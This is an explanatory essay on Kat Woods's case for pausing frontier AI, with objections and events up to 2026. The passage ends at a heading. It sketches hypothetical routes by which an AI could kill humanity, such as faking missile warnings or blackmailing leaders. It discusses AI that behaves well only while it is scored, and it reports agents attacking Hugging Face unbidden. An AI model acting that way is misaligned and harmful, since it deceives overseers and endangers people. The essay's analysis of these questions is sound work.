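# Kat Woods's case for pausing frontier AI and her support for PauseAI

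## Kat Woods and the first calls for a pause, 2022 to 2023

Kat Woods is a charity founder who runs Nonlinear, an organisation that finds and funds work on AI safety. She argues in public that the development of the most capable AI systems should slow down or stop until people know how to build them safely. She also asks people to give money and time to PauseAI, a campaign group that wants governments to agree on such a stop. She was not the first to call for a pause, which became a public demand between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Her own posts from 2022 dealt with the related questions of how to judge warnings of unlikely disasters and whether safety research might still succeed.

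Woods came to AI from global health. She co-founded Charity Science Health, which helped vaccinate more than 200,000 children in India. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated at the time that it did about as much good per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the notes to Clearer Thinking's podcast interview with her, *Concrete actions anyone can take to help improve AI safety* (2024). She then co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities. It had launched 18 charities, including Fortify Health and the Fish Welfare Initiative, by the time she gave a Foresight Institute talk on her later work.

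Nonlinear followed in March 2021. Woods announced it on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The post, *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund*, now appears under her forum name, Kat Spartz. She proposed to look for neglected ideas in AI safety and pay someone to carry them out. One tool was the request for proposals, in which a funder advertises a project and invites teams to bid for it, so that an idea can go ahead even if nobody is working on it yet. Some readers asked how founders without technical training would choose well. Woods answered that Nonlinear would keep to non-technical work for now, such as finding personal assistants for leading safety researchers.

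Nonlinear's best-known project, the Nonlinear Network, grew out of the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. AI safety lost a large source of funding, so Nonlinear offered emergency grants and shared the applications with around thirty other donors. Together they gave out roughly $500,000. In April 2023 Nonlinear used the same method to start the Network, where an applicant fills in one form that dozens of funders can read and assess independently. Nonlinear's own money came from similar donors. By December 2023 it had received nearly $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $250,000 from the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Nonlinear* entry.

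### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the training runs that would produce more capable ones. A training run is the long, expensive computation in which a model learns from data. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals match what people want from it. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that humanity dies out or survives in a ruined state with no hope of recovery.

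A pause is a halt to building AI more capable than today's until some safety condition is met. Existing systems stay in use. A slowdown is any measure that makes frontier AI advance more slowly without stopping it. Requiring six months of outside testing for every new model would be a slowdown, while banning the training of any model larger than the current largest until its makers can show it is safe would be a pause. Both are ways to gain time, which is how the EA Forum's *Slowing down AI* entry explains the idea. Writers on the subject use the two words loosely, and Woods switches between them.

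### Two posts from 2022

In August 2022 Woods published *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, in which a boy warns his village that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, find nothing and call him an alarmist. The next day he hears rustling and gives the same warning, but only some of them come. He protests that he never said there was a wolf, only that the odds were low but high enough to justify a warning, since a false alarm does far less harm than a missed wolf. On the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats the whole village.

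Woods argues that people should expect many false alarms before a catastrophe and treat them as only weak evidence that it won't happen. Her main example is disease. After SARS and the H1N1 flu did not become the disasters some had feared, people concluded that the experts were alarmist, and then COVID-19 arrived. She mentions nuclear war and AI only in passing, at the end.

A simple calculation, which is not in her post, supports her point. Suppose the warnings are independent and each has a 5% chance of coming true. The chance that none of fourteen comes true is 0.95^14, or about 49%. A boy whose estimates are accurate would therefore give fourteen warnings with no wolf almost half the time.

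Suppose the villagers start out thinking the boy is equally likely to be a good judge or a crank whose warnings are always false. After two false alarms, their trust in him should fall from 50% to about 47%, and after fourteen, to about 33%. By then they should be a little more doubtful, but not nearly certain enough to ignore his next warning.

By the same calculation, trust should fall much further when a forecaster claims to be sure. If the boy had warned of a 95% chance of a wolf, one night without a wolf should have cut the villagers' trust from 50% to about 5%. Woods passes over this when she moves from the boy's careful 5% to people whom the public hears saying that something "will definitely" go wrong very soon, and asks readers not to dismiss them when it doesn't. She explains that the media leave out the probabilities. That is a fair defence of a forecaster whose 5% became a certainty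 in the headlines, but not of one who really was certain.

In Woods's first version of the *Parable*, the boy gave higher odds with each warning. A commenter said this seemed to excuse the villagers for waiting until the number was high, and Woods agreed and changed the odds to 5% every time. Another reader thought that a boy who shouts whenever the odds pass 5% is like an oversensitive car alarm, which people sensibly ignore. The same reader doubted that the story fits existential risk at all, because it has one boy, whereas many people estimate existential risk and their estimates range from negligible to near-certain doom.

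Others asked how the boy could know that the chance was 5% and not 0.001%. It seems to me that this is a minor worry for a real wolf but a serious one for extinction, because nobody can build up a record of correct predictions about extinction.

A village could check the boy's figures for real wolves against years of sightings, but human extinction has no earlier cases to count, and fourteen quiet nights favour the lower figure by only about two to one. The villagers therefore have to judge his reasons for the number, and in the story his evidence is little more than a rustle in the bushes.

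Woods's second relevant post, "Two reasons we might be closer to solving alignment than it seems", followed in September. It is listed on LessWrong under her username, with Amber Dawn Ace, who wrote up Woods's ideas, as co-author. Woods joked that the researchers at a recent retreat had split into those who thought most AI safety research was useless and those who thought all of it was. She thought they were too confident, though she did not say they were wrong to worry, and she allowed that one could defend a chance of doom as high as 95% if things went on as they were.

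Her first reason is that research progress is hard to predict in either direction. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped build the first aeroplane. People who worry about AI use such stories to argue that dangerous systems could arrive sooner than experts think. Woods replied that the same reasoning must apply to alignment, which could also be solved sooner than expected. She argued that people at the edge of knowledge always feel stuck, so feeling stuck is little evidence of how far off the answer is.

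The second reason was that hardly anyone had tried. Woods counted about 150 people working full-time on technical AI safety, up from about five a decade earlier, and thought the problem probably needed tens of thousands of researchers for several decades. She therefore did not think slow progress by such a small group was a reason to despair.

A commenter objected that companies with a hard technical problem assign their best people to it, not ten thousand people, and that newcomers to alignment were already taking up the time of the researchers most likely to make progress. The commenter added that startups can measure themselves by money, but alignment has no similar measure, so a crowd would drift towards work that only looks like progress. Woods answered that more people would bring more research agendas and a better chance that one of them was right, and that it would be very surprising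 if 150 were the ideal number.

It is unclear from her two reasons whether safe methods or dangerous AI will come first. If both might be a year away, the uncertainty is not reassuring. If alignment needs tens of thousands of people for several decades, the research will probably come too late unless somebody delays dangerous AI. Woods did not draw that conclusion in the post, though it is close to an argument for a pause. By April 2023 she and her colleagues were saying that they started the Nonlinear Network with AI safety because of their "short timelines", their belief that very powerful AI was near.

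### Pausing becomes a public demand

On 22 December 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She complained that people who feared AI would kill everyone had spent some fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed stopping the dangerous kind as unrealistic. She thought they were holding the two plans to different standards. Grace had no strong view on whether to try to slow AI research, but she thought the first guess should be "probably" and that the idea deserved real thought before anyone rejected it.

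She used "slowing down" broadly. It could mean less progress in general, a shift of money and people towards safer kinds of work, or what was effectively a pause, with some category of research halted until there was strong confidence in its safety.

In much of the essay, Grace argued against the belief that nobody can resist a valuable technology. She listed technologies that caution or ethics had held back even though she guessed they were worth a lot of money, including nuclear energy, human cloning, gene drives and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can be slow even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concluded that economic forces are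 weaker than people think.

The list is good evidence that restraint is common but weaker evidence that it is wise. The vaccine case suggests the opposite, since delay probably led to many deaths. Most of Grace's examples also don't involve rivals who each fear that the other will get there first. She opened with the blogger Scott Alexander's version of this objection, that safety advocates would mainly slow the United States and the more careful companies, and the reckless would win. She answered that coordination doesn't require a world government. She argued that stigma, professional norms and recognition of the danger also lead people to hold back, and that researchers, funders, chip makers and lawmakers can each act separately.

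The idea drew wide press coverage three months later, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that over 1,100 people had signed by 29 March 2023. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were also among them. The number later passed 30,000, but no company paused. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that September that he had never expected it to stop the companies, and that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". By then effective altruists were formally debating on their forum whether to campaign for a pause, a subject Grace had found close to taboo nine months earlier.

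The letter also gave the new campaign its name. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, an American organisation separate from PauseAI, says she took the word "pause" from the letter and was encouraged by later polls that showed wide public agreement. The Future of Life Institute helps fund both organisations, though Elmore describes them as otherwise independent of it.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to the Longterm Wiki. Seven people came to its first protest, in Brussels, at a venue where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to speak. PauseAI asks governments to agree on an international pause in training the largest models. Developers could still train smaller models, and people could keep using existing systems. The proposal differs from the open letter mainly in how long the pause would last. Meindertsma told the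 host, Spencer Greenberg, in Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024) that it should last until developers can build AI that is "provably safe", meaning mathematically guaranteed not to escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

Greenberg pressed him on whether anyone could meet that condition. An AI that finds flaws in software can help a programmer repair them or a criminal exploit them, and it cannot distinguish between the two uses. Meindertsma conceded the point. He said that perhaps a provably safe system should not have the ability at all, and he was not convinced that anyone could build such a system or sure how to define it. Taken literally, then, the demand might amount to a permanent ban. In practice, he seemed to want something looser, in which experts would draw up a standard and democratic governments would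 decide when AI was safe enough to continue and who should control it. He answered the complaint that this left companies uncertain by saying that a pause, unlike the arrival of superhuman AI, is reversible. That is a reason to stop while in doubt, but it does not specify what a company would have to show before it could continue.

It is unclear when Woods joined these calls. None of her LessWrong posts as KatWoods from August 2022 to September 2025 has a title that argues for a pause, although she also posts on Twitter and may have argued for one there. The pause symbol beside her name on Spartz's 2021 launch post does not show when she took this view, because the forum displays an author's current name on old posts. The Foresight Institute's undated summary of her talk includes the phrase "buying time for alignment research", but the wording is the organiser's. Her earliest known full statement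 of her view is the interview that Clearer Thinking published on 4 July 2024, ten weeks after Meindertsma appeared on the same podcast.

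## Her 2024 case for slowing AI, and the objections to it

In an August 2023 interview, Sentientism's *An Aligned AGI would end factory farming*, Woods said of AI that "we should slow it down", but the conversation was mostly about ethics and animals. She gave her reasons more fully eleven months later, when Spencer Greenberg asked her on the Clearer Thinking podcast why slowing AI was so important. Her short answer was that people are creating something like a new species that will soon be smarter than they are, and that they don't know how to control it.

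She thought the AI of mid-2024 was already smarter than about half of humanity. It scored above 100 on IQ tests and had more knowledge than any living person, though it was only average at handling new problems and might still struggle with tic-tac-toe. Those models are now long out of date, but her argument depended only on AI continuing to improve.

### The least capable AI that could kill everyone

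Woods uses the term "minimum viable x-risk" for the least capable AI that could kill everyone. She thinks AI could become that dangerous before it reaches either of the milestones other people ask about, which are matching humans at most tasks and becoming superintelligent, meaning vastly smarter than any human. An AI only as clever as Einstein might be deadly enough if a dictator could run a billion copies of it, all working together.

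Greenberg asked whether she meant an AI that could kill everyone or one that was also likely to. Woods said she worried about both, and compared the first to nuclear weapons, which have not wiped out humanity but which she wishes nobody had developed. If the ability to kill everyone is dangerous in itself, then even a perfectly obedient AI can be a minimum viable x-risk, because it would obey a terrorist. Woods counts such misuse as a second route to disaster, alongside an AI that pursues its own goals, and solving alignment would prevent only the latter.

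She suggested several ways AI could do it, including blackmailing leaders, releasing smallpox and starting a nuclear war. Greenberg said such stories can sound like magic and asked her to lay out the steps from GPT-4 to such an outcome. Woods chose nuclear war, which she said an AI could start by faking warnings of incoming missiles or paying people to stage a provocation. It could then deal with whoever survived. She thought each story unlikely, but compared the situation to playing chess against a grandmaster, where you know who will win without knowing how.

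But chess players start with equal pieces, whereas an AI would start without hands or money. The stories matter more than she acknowledges, because they have to show how it could get those things. Her most convincing detail is that an AI could simply hire people.

### Why it would do harm

Woods expects AI to be indifferent to people rather than to hate them, and her evidence is how people treat animals. She says humans are causing a mass extinction because they want the land, even though many of them are fond of animals, and that nobody cancels a building because there is an ant colony on the site.

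In the 2023 interview, she had explained why an indifferent AI would want anything that people have. She said she could live happily on almost nothing, but she seeks money because it is useful for helping others. She could imagine an AI seeking money and influence because they would be useful for its final goal, whatever that was.

She also argues that few of the almost endless goals an AI might have would leave people and animals flourishing. If the AI that runs Facebook's advertising became superintelligent and its only goal was still to get clicks, it might keep people alive in terrible conditions, clicking on adverts and unable to die. Woods thinks it is better to be an ant than a farmed chicken, because people want something from chickens that requires the chickens to live and suffer. By the same reasoning, an AI whose goals narrowly missed human values could be worse than one that killed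 everyone. She told Sentientism that if superintelligence arrived tomorrow, she hoped "we're just dead".

This is hard to reconcile with another of her remarks to Greenberg. When he mentioned permanent dictatorships, she said they concerned her less than extinction because hardly anything except death is permanent. But if an AI prevented people from dying, they would be in the kind of permanent bad state she had just called hard to achieve.

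The tiny target is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of possible bad goals doesn't determine how often training will produce one. Almost every possible string of letters is nonsense, yet a trained language model seldom writes nonsense.

Woods has a separate reason to expect that training won't teach an AI what its makers intend. Evolution gave humans a taste for sweet food and sex because those desires led to survival and children. Then people invented birth control, and many, including Woods, chose to have sex without having children. An AI could likewise learn something that looks like helpfulness in training but turns out to be different in the outside world. She mentioned Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, which had threatened users while its makers struggled to stop it. When her 2023 interviewer was encouraged by ChatGPT's kind words about animals, she answered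 that it was probably just good at working out what he wanted to hear.

### Proof before release

Woods wants a pause or slowdown, not a permanent ban. She told Greenberg that people should build the new species "when we know how to do it safely", and that they don't know yet. A delay would give them time to find out, especially through interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing by looking inside it. If researchers could see that an AI was plotting to kill everyone, they could decide not to turn it on.

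Woods compares AI to medicine, where a company has to prove that a drug is safe before selling it. The comparison supports putting the burden of proof on the developer, but medical rules are looser than the ones her argument requires. A company can make an unapproved drug and study it for years, because a drug in storage harms nobody. An AI that can hire people or break into computers might do harm while its makers were still testing it, so her argument requires restrictions on building AI as well as selling it. Regulators also approve medicines that harm some patients if the benefits are large enough, and Woods did not explain what would count as proof that an AI is safe.

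In the meantime she wants an "AI harvest", in which companies stop making more capable models and build products with the ones they have. Cleo Nardo had already used the image in an April 2023 post called "AI Summer Harvest", according to LessWrong's list of writing on slowing AI.

### Animals are a poor guide to training

The comparison with animals supports one part of Woods's argument well, which is that a powerful species can do enormous harm without malice. Even some affection for the victims may not protect them, since people who love animals still eat them.

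The comparison with chickens is much weaker as evidence that AI will be indifferent in the first place. Chickens had no part in shaping human desires, whereas people choose what to reward in an AI. Dogs may be a closer match, since people bred them to be good companions, but people were the stronger species in that case. They would be the weaker side when shaping a more powerful AI, and there is no good precedent for that in nature.

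Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, emphasises this difference in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), a contribution to that year's forum debate on a pause. Belrose points out that developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. The standard training method, gradient descent, calculates which small changes to those numbers would most improve the AI's score, makes them, and repeats. A secret plan to kill people would not improve the score, and gradient descent favours simple solutions, so Belrose thinks training would almost surely weaken the plan.

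She also rejects the birth control example. She argues that AI training should be compared to the brain's own reward system, which reliably gives people empathy and parental feelings. But she also lists a desire for revenge among the things it reliably produces, so the traits it instills are not always good.

A reader objected that training might only teach an AI to play a nicer character. Belrose replied that having a goal means continuing to pursue it in new situations, so the question is how well an AI's training carries over to them. That seems to me the real disagreement with Woods. Training can correct only what affects the score, so if an AI behaves perfectly whenever it is being scored, its trainers have no direct way to correct what it would do elsewhere. They can read every number in the network but may not understand what the numbers mean, which is why Woods puts so much hope in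 interpretability.

Experience since 2024 gives both sides some support. Models have become better at doing what users want and following safety rules, and they behave well in most conversations. But confidence fell in 2026, only a few months after researchers had sounded optimistic. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) attributes the change to a series of incidents, especially the hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* (2026) also reports growing calls for a pause after well-publicised alignment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

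*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The admission carries some weight because his company sells the results of scaling. None of this establishes that current models have the hidden goals Woods fears, but it does suggest that polite behavior in a chat window is not enough evidence to judge a model by.

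### The accelerationists' objections

Woods has mostly encountered accelerationist arguments through Greenberg, who asked her why AI would want to harm anyone, whether a more powerful AI might also be wiser, and whether stopping was realistic. He didn't ask about people who would die waiting for the benefits of AI. None of the posts she published on LessWrong as KatWoods up to September 2025 has a title about the accelerationists' case either.

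Matthew Barnett, who also took part in the 2023 debate, has made that case in detail. He expects advanced AI to speed up medicine and make billions of people much richer. He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He estimates that nearly a billion people would die in those ten years whom faster medical progress might have saved.

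Barnett's figure of a billion is too high, since about 60 million people die each year from all causes, or roughly 600 million in a decade. But his method still works with the lower figure. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, an assumption that favors his argument. A year's delay would then result in 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million deaths on average. The delay is therefore worth it if it lowers the risk by more than three-quarters of a percentage point.

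That threshold is not absurdly high, and someone as worried as Woods would probably expect a year of safety work to meet it. Barnett doesn't expect that, because he thinks the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. Woods didn't give Greenberg a figure for the risk or for how much delay would reduce it.

The calculation leaves out suffering, which matters more to Woods than death. Her fear of a near miss strengthens the case for delay. But she also says factory farming is, as far as she can tell, the worst thing that has ever happened, and she imagines a well-aligned superintelligence shutting it down. Each year of delay would then mean another year of factory farming, which by her own values must be a very great harm.

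Some supporters of a pause say that Barnett's calculation misses the main loss, since extinction would also prevent all future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that humans spreading through space could number more than 10^23, a figure that would outweigh any medical benefit. Barnett answers that an asteroid might leave the planet empty, but an AI that killed humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own. Woods does not need to settle that dispute, because her argument is mainly about people and animals who could be alive when extinction happens.

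Another of Barnett's arguments threatens her medicine comparison more directly. He says that cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and that halting development would interrupt this process. This describes most technologies well, but it assumes that people survive the mistakes. A minimum viable x-risk marks the point after which they might not. Below that point, Barnett's method is probably better than thinking about safety in the abstract, but nobody knows where the point is.

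The usual reply to the objection about lost benefits is that they will still be available later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once wanted to build AI as fast as possible and now wants to stop it, calls "now or never" a false choice. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he says the real choice is between rushing, which he thinks would kill everyone, and taking the time to do the job properly. This reply works for humanity as a whole, but not for people who die during the wait and never receive the benefits.

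Woods's harvest is a better answer because people would still benefit from AI in the meantime. A commenter on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* expects economic growth to rise comfortably above 5% a year even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving at 2027 levels, as people adapted it to uses such as robotics. Zvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many signers of a 2026 letter on the pace of AI want roughly what Woods wanted, with AI spreading into medicine and science but no superintelligence.

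Barnett would say that the benefits still available during a pause leave out the most valuable one. He doubts that specialised medical AI can cure ageing, because medicine also depends on factories, supply chains and other industries that only general-purpose AI could speed up. He says more research money in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because no industry could yet supply liquid helium on a large scale. A comment on *The costs of caution* argues that caution about large language models need not delay other useful AI, but the same discussion includes a warning that an AI as good with virus genomes as GPT-4 is with language would threaten civilisation. If that is right, a specialised medical tool could be a minimum viable x-risk.

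Greenberg also asked whether an AI powerful enough to kill everyone might be wise enough not to. Woods again drew a comparison with animals, saying that humans are far more intelligent than pigs, and pigs have not benefited. Philosophers call the general idea the orthogonality thesis, which *Quick pig based intuition pump on superintelligence* explains as the view that intelligence puts no limit on which goals an agent can pursue.

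The thesis is only that a brilliant and cruel AI is possible, with no estimate of how likely one is. Woods thinks intelligence helps once an AI's goals are right. In 2023 she said she could accept an AI with Yudkowsky's values, even though he doubts that most animals are sentient, because the AI would discover his mistake and correct it. She told Greenberg that an aligned AI would become easier to control as it got smarter, since it would know what people wanted, while a misaligned one would become harder to control.

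Barnett also disputes the comparison with pigs, because pigs can't negotiate or sign contracts, while people and AIs will be able to talk to each other. He would rather compare people and AIs to human groups of unequal power, which often trade instead of fighting. A critic pointed out that slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved. Barnett answered that communication makes peaceful trade possible and good institutions make it likely. But trade protects the weaker side only while it has something that the stronger side can't take or make more cheaply, and people may have little like that to offer a superintelligence.

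### Objections from safety researchers

Some people who worry about AI, including Belrose, think a pause would make it more dangerous. Belrose first argues that alignment researchers need powerful models to work on. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they mostly argued about theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led much of that work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. Belrose calls those years the last "pause" and expects alignment research to fail again during another one.

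A reader of the post replied that the failure of the old approach does not mean the new one works. Woods never answered Belrose directly, but her remarks on interpretability suggest the reply that nobody understood the existing models, so researchers still had plenty to study. That reply is stronger now than in 2024, because Belrose was objecting to a freeze at the level of GPT-4, and a pause today would leave researchers with far more capable systems.

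Belrose's second reason is the compute overhang, the unused computing power that would build up during a pause. She noted that most proposals would stop companies from training bigger models but let chips keep improving. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, it grows 16-fold in a ten-year pause and 256-fold in a twenty-year one. A company that resumed training could then make a sudden leap, without intermediate models that would let it discover problems along the way. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from such leaps.

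Chips would have improved without a pause as well, so the leap would bring AI roughly to where it would otherwise have been, only later. But a pause could make AI advance suddenly instead of gradually. David Manheim, who argued for international limits in the same debate, agreed that stopping for a while and then removing every restriction would be dangerous, but said nobody was proposing that. Woods wasn't either, since her medicine rule would still require each new model to pass its tests after the pause. The overhang is therefore mainly an objection to a pause that collapses early, and how serious it is depends on whether governments could enforce a pause.

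Tom Davidson, who studies the transition to advanced AI, suggested in 2026 that an international pause would be much more useful, plausibly ten times more, once AI can help substantially with the problems the pause is meant to solve. He would prefer a pause in two years to one now. He thinks stopping soon after GPT-4, roughly what Woods was asking for in 2024, would have achieved almost nothing useful. He is tentative about all of this, and he still supports work that brings a pause closer.

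If Davidson's factor of ten is right, waiting is the better bet, even when it is risky, unless a pause now is more than ten times as likely to happen as a later one that comes in time to matter. Pause advocates have challenged the assumptions behind this reasoning. Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI risk, asked why there could be only one pause, since an early one could create the institutions and precedent for another. He also fears that AI will learn to speed up science and manipulate people before it is good at philosophy or long-term strategy, because those subjects provide little quick feedback for training, and that by the time AI could help, it might be helping with the wrong things.

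David Krueger, an AI researcher who wants development to stop now, compares the plan to wait to driving towards a cliff in fog. It works only if the driver knows where the edge is and brakes in time, and if nobody has cut the brakes. Greenberg did not raise the case for waiting with Woods, and she did not address it, but she told him that people were already "potentially close" to building a minimum viable x-risk. She was therefore worried in 2024 that the danger was near, while Davidson thinks there was still little to gain by stopping then.

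## Her argument that a pause can work, tested against events to 2026

Greenberg told Woods that many people find the idea of a pause ridiculous because hundreds of companies are working on AI. She answered that people slow technology down all the time, usually by regulating it. She told Clearer Thinking that she normally dislikes this, but would welcome almost any regulation of AI because almost any would slow it down.

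The history of American nuclear power supports her argument, though she didn't mention it. Until 2023, no reactor in the United States whose construction began after 1978 had produced electricity. Congress never banned reactors, but stricter safety rules, weak demand and high interest rates made them too expensive. Meanwhile, China built dozens. Regulation can nearly stop an industry in one country while it grows in another, so the harder question is whether rivals would stop too.

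### Cloning, nuclear weapons and biological weapons

Woods's first example was human cloning, which she said people could have done for decades but decided against. Many countries do ban it, and there is no confirmed case of a cloned baby. But it is doubtful that safe human cloning has been possible for decades. Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep only in 2018, and most of the embryos died. Cloning was easy to give up because it barely works and few people would gain much from it, and neither is true of AI.

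Gene editing is a closer test. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court later sent him to prison. The taboo had stopped almost everyone else. His breach did limited harm, but Woods thinks a single breach of an AI pause might kill everyone.

Her nuclear example is better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Woods exaggerated when she said that the vast majority of countries want them, since most have never tried to build one and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. The more serious problem is that a pause in AI would have to restrain the leaders, while non-proliferation restrained the latecomers. The United States and the Soviet Union went on building until the world had about 70,000 warheads, nearly all of them theirs.

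Nuclear testing is a better precedent for that. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb in history. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned all tests except underground ones, and they kept to it. Bitter rivals can therefore agree to hold back, even after one of them has abandoned an earlier deal. It helped that each could detect the others' explosions from far away, and that all three could keep improving their weapons through underground tests.

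The history of biological weapons is much less encouraging than Woods suggested when she said that progress on them had slowed immensely. Armies have seldom used them, as she said, but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

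The convention had no inspectors, but an AI treaty could. They would be looking for something much larger than a laboratory, because frontier training needs huge data centres that use a lot of electricity. From the outside, though, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing.

### Copying is easier than inventing

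Woods expects an AI pause to be easier to maintain than nuclear non-proliferation. She said North Korea could never have invented the bomb and got it by copying someone else's work. She argued that if nobody builds dangerous AI, there will be nothing to copy. She added that even the United States can't create a second Silicon Valley.

The history of nuclear weapons supports her point about copying. Spies gave Soviet scientists the design of the American bomb, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold North Korea equipment for enriching uranium. But in AI the country to worry about is China, which has large AI companies and many excellent researchers, some of whom have published training methods of their own. If American companies stopped, China might not need to copy anyone.

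American developers have accused Chinese companies of copying their models by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is a standard technique, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of China's progress comes from it.

If Chinese companies depend heavily on distilling American models, that helps Woods's case, because their progress would slow once American companies stopped producing better models to copy. But existing models would still be available during a pause, so followers could keep distilling them until they caught up, and they might then be well placed to go further. A comfortable American lead might therefore gradually disappear during a pause, and American leaders would probably foresee this and hesitate to start one.

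### "I'll stop if you stop"

Woods thought the American and Chinese sides were closer to agreement than they seemed. American companies said they couldn't slow down because China might get there first, and she said the Chinese government was making the same argument about the United States. If each was racing only because the other was, she argued, they could meet and promise to stop together.

Greenberg asked whether they really wanted to stop or just didn't want to fall behind. Woods admitted that they might only be saying the right thing, but she was willing to push them to follow through. Her plan depends on which is true. If both sides most want a joint stop, each only needs confidence that the other will keep its word. But if each would rather continue while the other stops, both have a reason to cheat even if they trust each other, so they need inspections and penalties as well as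 promises.

The best evidence for her argument came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In January 2026 he still thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). By September he had changed his mind, and he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His two reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

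Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX quickly backed the plan, as McKay (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*. Woods had hoped to push company leaders towards roughly this change of heart.

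But Amodei wanted less than she did. He said that pacing did not mean halting training, and that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense" because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from such weak models. According to McKay, his list of possible international agreements ended with a full pause, which he supported but thought unlikely. Yet in November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The two positions are hard to reconcile unless he was rejecting a pause that authoritarian states would ignore. His first reason for rejecting one, that such states must not build AI first, fits that reading.

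He also promised that the United States would keep its lead under a coordinated slowdown. That may reassure the US government, but it gives the Chinese government little reason to join. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Someone in the lead can be sincere and still prefer a slowdown that preserves the current order, so Greenberg's doubt remains.

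Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own, which shows that a leading company can accept some delay before its rivals do. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

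A meeting like Woods's took place on 29 September 2026, when President Trump gathered the heads of the industry at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms by saying that the companies would press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. They accepted outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, but no limit on what they could build. Bringing the rivals together proved easier than getting them to pause, at least when the host wanted faster development.

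The US and Chinese governments have made some progress too. In September they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both. Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release. Trump, however, had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he and Xi Jinping agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). They also discussed superintelligence without defining it.

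All this is evidence against the view that China and the United States can't cooperate on AI at all, but it gives little support to Woods's claim that they are "already all on board" with stopping. A hotline lets each side keep racing with less fear of a misunderstanding, though the officials who run it may later negotiate limits.

### Britain and the slave trade

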